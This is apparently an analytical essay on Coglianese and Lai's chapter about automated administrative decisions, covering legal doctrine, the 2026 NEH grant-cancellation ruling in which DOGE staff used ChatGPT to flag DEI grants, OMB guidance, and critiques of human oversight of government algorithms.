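An average error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. When one official misreads a rule, a colleague may read it correctly, so an applicant who tries again may get the right answer. A tool that misapplies a rule does so in every case of that kind. Staff might make 12,000 errors every year, while a tool makes 5,000 in nine years out of ten and 45,000 in the tenth, because nobody updated it after the law changed. The tool's average is lower, at 9,000, but it doesn't reflect the harm that could result if thousands of families lost their income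 at once in the bad year.

Coglianese and Lai's point that one algorithm may be easier to correct than a large workforce is stronger here. People can also repeat an error on a large scale, as when a whole office follows a mistaken manual. Easy correction helps less the longer an error goes unnoticed, and a tool that decides claims in 2 days can do a great deal of harm before the first appeals come back.

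Some decisions have no agreed right answer against which to count errors. Two fair-minded judges may agree on the facts about a defendant but disagree about how much risk to the public justifies keeping a parent from their children. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a bail judge must weigh the costs of incarceration as well as public safety, but they count errors only by how defendants would behave. The chapter's requirement of a precise goal should keep agencies from automating the vaguest tasks. It helps less when only part of a decision is measurable, because a tool can score well on that part while the agency neglects the rest. In such cases an agency can still compare cost, speed and consistency, but it should not call the result a gain in accuracy.

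In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, a 2021 essay that the chapter cites, Coglianese argued that an automated government might be more accurate and accountable but less empathic, though he cautioned against overstating how much empathy existing bureaucracies show. Asking users whether they feel well served, one of the chapter's questions, would reveal some of this loss. It would miss cases in which an official's sympathy also draws out information, as when a claimant mentions a second illness only because the official asks how she has been sleeping. The invented office would save $24 million a year by automating and could spend part of that on staff with time for such conversations, but only if the agency planned for this before it cut the jobs.

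## Justifying automation to courts and the public

An agency has to defend even an automated system that works well, because a lawsuit or public outcry can end its use. Coglianese and Lai conclude that US doctrine contains no "intrinsic" bar to automated decisions, even when no person takes part in them. This is a prediction about how judges will rule, based largely on how they have treated human officials. But Coglianese and Lai expect an agency that develops a system carelessly to lose in court, either for denying due process or under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the test by which US courts set aside agency decisions that lack adequate reasons or evidence.

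### Five legal worries

Automation raises the worry that nobody is accountable for a decision made by software. This worry is mildest with a human in the loop, when a person makes the final decision with the system's help. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consult a risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis had objected that the company that produced the score kept its method secret, but the court reasoned that the score was not the "determinative factor" in his sentence.

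When no human is in the loop, the software's output is the decision, which raises an issue under the nondelegation doctrine. The doctrine requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Coglianese and Lai argue that courts have accepted principles as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity", and that an objective function is far more precise. The second argument is weaker because the doctrine concerns what Congress wrote. The Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that an agency cannot save an overbroad statute by adopting a narrower standard of its own.

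Coglianese and Lai argue that automated decisions can satisfy due process, even though it seems to call for a human who listens. They say the *Mathews* balancing test favours whichever process makes fewer mistakes at lower cost, and that agencies can open a system's design to advisory committees, peer reviewers and public comment. They also suggest that due process might one day require algorithms. But to contest the loss of her benefit, a woman needs to know which fact about her the system got wrong, and she can't learn that from a low error rate across 100,000 claims.

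Machine-learning systems make transparency difficult because their outputs are hard to explain. Coglianese and Lai expect courts to accept a general account of how a system works and what data it uses, as courts already defer to agencies on complex modelling. Agencies may withhold some details, since freedom-of-information law protects trade secrets and law-enforcement strategies.

Privacy law already governs the Social Security numbers and biometric records that agencies hold. Machine learning also lets agencies combine harmless records to infer something private, such as a person's sexual orientation or politics. An official who used such an inference against someone would be unlawfully abusing their discretion, as Coglianese and Lai point out, but the law protects only people who find out that this happened.

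Automated systems raise equal protection concerns because they may reproduce racial or gender bias in their training data. Intentional bias is plainly unconstitutional, but Coglianese and Lai think claimants will struggle to prove it from a system's outputs alone. A machine-learning model does not show how much weight race received, and its objective will normally be neutral, such as predicting who is eligible. Coglianese and Lai therefore expect few claims without independent evidence of intent to trigger the strict review that courts reserve for racial classifications.

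### The humanities-grants ruling

A case about the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, museums and archives, tested several of these predictions. In early 2025, NEH staff rated existing grants by how much they involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that staff had marked "N/A" and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a reason, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and later testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

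ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for an edition of the laws of ancient Rome. Fox copied its answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose grants for cancellation. In early April, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. It cancelled 1,057 of them as DEI, using lists that combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings, and the rest because they dated from the Biden administration.

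The grant recipients won in May 2026. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by punishing disfavoured viewpoints, and also violated equal protection. She also held that DOGE had no legal power over the grants. The ruling would not stop an authorised official from using software for a lawful purpose, so it is consistent with the claim that the law does not inherently prohibit automation.

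The case fits the chapter's prediction about discrimination less well. ChatGPT's output included written reasons for its labels. It labelled a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, as DEI because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox testified that he agreed, because the film was "focused on a singular race". He had also searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". McMahon therefore treated the case as one of explicit classification, which triggers strict scrutiny whatever the government's motive.

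Two grants were for veterans' discussion programmes. ChatGPT answered yes for the one about Chinese American veterans and no for the one that brought together veterans and other residents of West Texas. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) calls evidence this direct "extremely rare" in constitutional cases. The prompt named DEI, not race, so it bears most directly on the finding about viewpoints. The evidence of racial classification came from ChatGPT's answers, Fox's search terms and his testimony.

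A language model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but that made no difference here because DOGE had adopted the reasons as its own. When the government tried to blame ChatGPT for the classifications, McMahon replied that the software was the government's "chosen instrument".

Coglianese and Lai's prediction may still hold for the systems they had in mind, which produce no written reasons. Even with a chatbot, a more cautious official could have asked for only a yes or no, and the plaintiffs would have had much less evidence to show the court.

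The case also qualifies what Coglianese and Lai say about transparency. A general explanation can satisfy a court only if it truthfully describes how the agency decided. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record, and none mentioned AI. McMahon ordered a fuller search, and only the roughly 3,700 documents that followed revealed the use of ChatGPT. An agency that relies on a language model should keep its prompts and the model's answers and expect to hand them over.

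The grant cancellations would have been unlawful even if the software had identified DEI grants perfectly. McMahon found it irrelevant whether a grant really concerned DEI, because the government may not cancel grants for expressing a view it disfavours. The chapter's preconditions require a goal to be precise, but an agency must also check that the law allows it to pursue that goal.

McMahon left the arbitrary-and-capricious claims undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear them in a dispute over grants. The case therefore has not tested the prediction that careless systems will fail that kind of review. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on the companion case, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the litigation was continuing in late August.

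### How much justification a system needs

Coglianese and Lai expect the risk of controversy to depend on how far a system displaces human judgement and how much is at stake. A system can supply an input that an official considers, a default that stands unless an official overrides it, or the final decision. Software that refused a claim unless a caseworker stepped in within ten days would be setting a default. The chapter's own examples fit the scheme like this:

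| Use | What the software supplies | Stakes | Risk of controversy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting office passwords | Final decision | Very low | Very low |
| Risk score in *State v. Loomis* | Input | A criminal sentence | High enough to reach a state's highest court |
| Business permits and licences | Anything from an input to the final decision | Large sums of money | Substantial, even for an input |
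| Commercial pilots' licences | Final decision | Passengers' lives | Very high |

The scheme is sensible, but an agency can easily misclassify a system. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which would make them an input. But McMahon noted that the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. An agency should therefore classify a system by how often officials depart from its advice, not by what the manual says they may do.

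The stakes for the people affected are also a better guide than the risk of controversy to how much care a system deserves. The NEH plaintiffs included national scholarly associations with lawyers, but a disabled person who loses a few hours of home care may never sue, so a harmful system can run for years without controversy.

### Testing and procurement

For high-stakes systems that set defaults or make decisions, Coglianese and Lai recommend a series of safeguards, each of which can expose a different failure:

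1. Give public notice and involve the public in the design. People who know the programme can spot a badly chosen goal, or a circumstance that the data leave out.
2. Publish the test data. Outsiders can then see whether a good average hides many errors in one group.
3. Bring in peer reviewers or an outside auditor. They may find that the developers tested the system on cases it had already seen in training, which makes it look better than it is.
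4. Run the system alongside staff. Disagreements show which real cases it misreads.
5. Keep checking soon after launch, while experienced staff remain. Some errors appear only in live use.
6. Retest after each upgrade. A new version can raise overall accuracy and still get wrong a kind of case that the old one got right.
7. Secure access to information in the contract. A supplier's refusal warns the agency that it may be unable to explain its decisions in court.

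An agency that buys its software has to settle the contract terms first, because most of the other steps depend on them, though the chapter discusses the contract last. Coglianese and Lai also advise agencies to be sceptical of sales pitches, since the public will hold the agency responsible if the system fails.

DOGE had the material for the fourth step but did not use it. NEH staff had already judged the grants that Fox gave to ChatGPT to be unrelated to DEI, so each time ChatGPT classified one as related, it contradicted people who knew the field. A tester would have looked into those disagreements, but Fox used them to add grants to the cancellation list.

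Ascher recommends that agencies use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the output. Coglianese took a similar position in his 2026 essay.

Federal agencies now have to take some of these precautions. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies on the president's behalf, issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, the day after Fox carried out most of the cancellations. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This definition combines Coglianese and Lai's two factors but uses a threshold instead of their sliding scale, so a tool that supplies one minor input to a permit decision could fall outside it.

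Agencies had a year to make high-impact systems comply or stop using them. They must test a system before deployment, assess its likely effects, have someone who did not develop it review that assessment, and monitor it in use. They must also train its operators, provide human oversight, seek feedback from users and the public, and give people a way to appeal. The right to appeal is a useful addition to the chapter's list because it can expose a mistake in a single case that would not show up in an average.

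In other respects the memorandum requires less. Agencies do not have to publish their test data, hire an outside auditor or run a system alongside staff, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by giving written reasons. Agencies answer mainly to OMB for compliance. They also publish inventories of their AI systems, but the public can learn little about how well a system performed from an entry recording that it was tested. In December 2025, OMB added memorandum M-26-04, which directs agencies buying language models to obtain documentation from suppliers and to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The documentation serves the same purpose as the chapter's advice on contracts.

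### Objections about oversight and expertise

M-25-21 and the *Loomis* decision both present human involvement as a reassurance. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this reassurance is often false. He compared the expectations of human overseers in 41 policies with research on how people behave. People often miss an algorithm's errors, and they also overrule it when it is right. So a rule requiring oversight can make a faulty tool look safe and shift the blame to the official who uses it.

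Green would require an agency to show first that an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the algorithm before the agency could adopt it.

The NEH case supports Green's distrust of nominal oversight, and shows that oversight can also fail when the overseer notices an error but lacks the power to correct it. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, noticed that some of the reasons made no sense, although nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote them. He asked DOGE to spare those grants, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

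Coglianese and Lai have a good answer to the objection about evidence, because they rely mainly on testing. An agency can try a tool alongside its staff and measure how officials perform with it as well as how it performs alone. Green's research does weaken their suggestion that using software to inform decisions is safer than letting it make them, at least where officials approve whatever it proposes.

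One possible answer to the demand for democratic approval is that human processes seldom face such a vote, and that delay also harms people. The tool in the earlier claims office example would prevent 3,000 wrong decisions a year, so waiting two years for approval would let 6,000 more through. But the tool would also make 1,000 more errors a year in group B. Whether to accept that trade is a political question, and managers and engineers have no special authority to settle it. Approval by elected representatives therefore makes sense for a system like this one, but not for one that resets passwords.

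The law professors Danielle Citron and Ryan Calo raise a deeper problem in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), which predates the chapter. They argue that legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can adapt to new circumstances, so an agency that hands its decisions to software it does not understand gives up the qualities that justified its power. They want agencies to adopt technology only where it strengthens those qualities.

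One example in "Assessing Automated Administration" is home care in Arkansas under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Nurses there had used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed. In 2016, the state turned to an algorithm that sorted people into groups with set hours, and many lost a large share of their care. Officials struggled to explain the cuts. Lawsuits then uncovered mistakes in how the software handled conditions such as cerebral palsy, and a state court eventually stopped Arkansas from using the system because the state had not properly consulted the public.

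Coglianese and Lai could fairly say that Arkansas skipped the steps they recommend. Public notice would have brought in patients and nurses who knew what the care was for, and a trial alongside the nurses would have revealed the cuts before anyone lost help. The algorithm also applied fixed rules and did not learn from data, so the case is weak evidence about machine learning. The old system had flaws too, since two nurses could give similar patients different hours.

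They could add that choosing a goal, testing a system and correcting it are also forms of expertise. This answers much of the objection, but officials who only supervise software will gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. After ten years, an agency might have nobody left who had ever assessed a patient. The chapter's warning about losing staff expertise covers the period just after launch, when the danger is smallest. An agency could guard against the later loss by having staff decide a random sample of cases every year without seeing the software's answer. This would also give the agency fresh cases for retesting the software.
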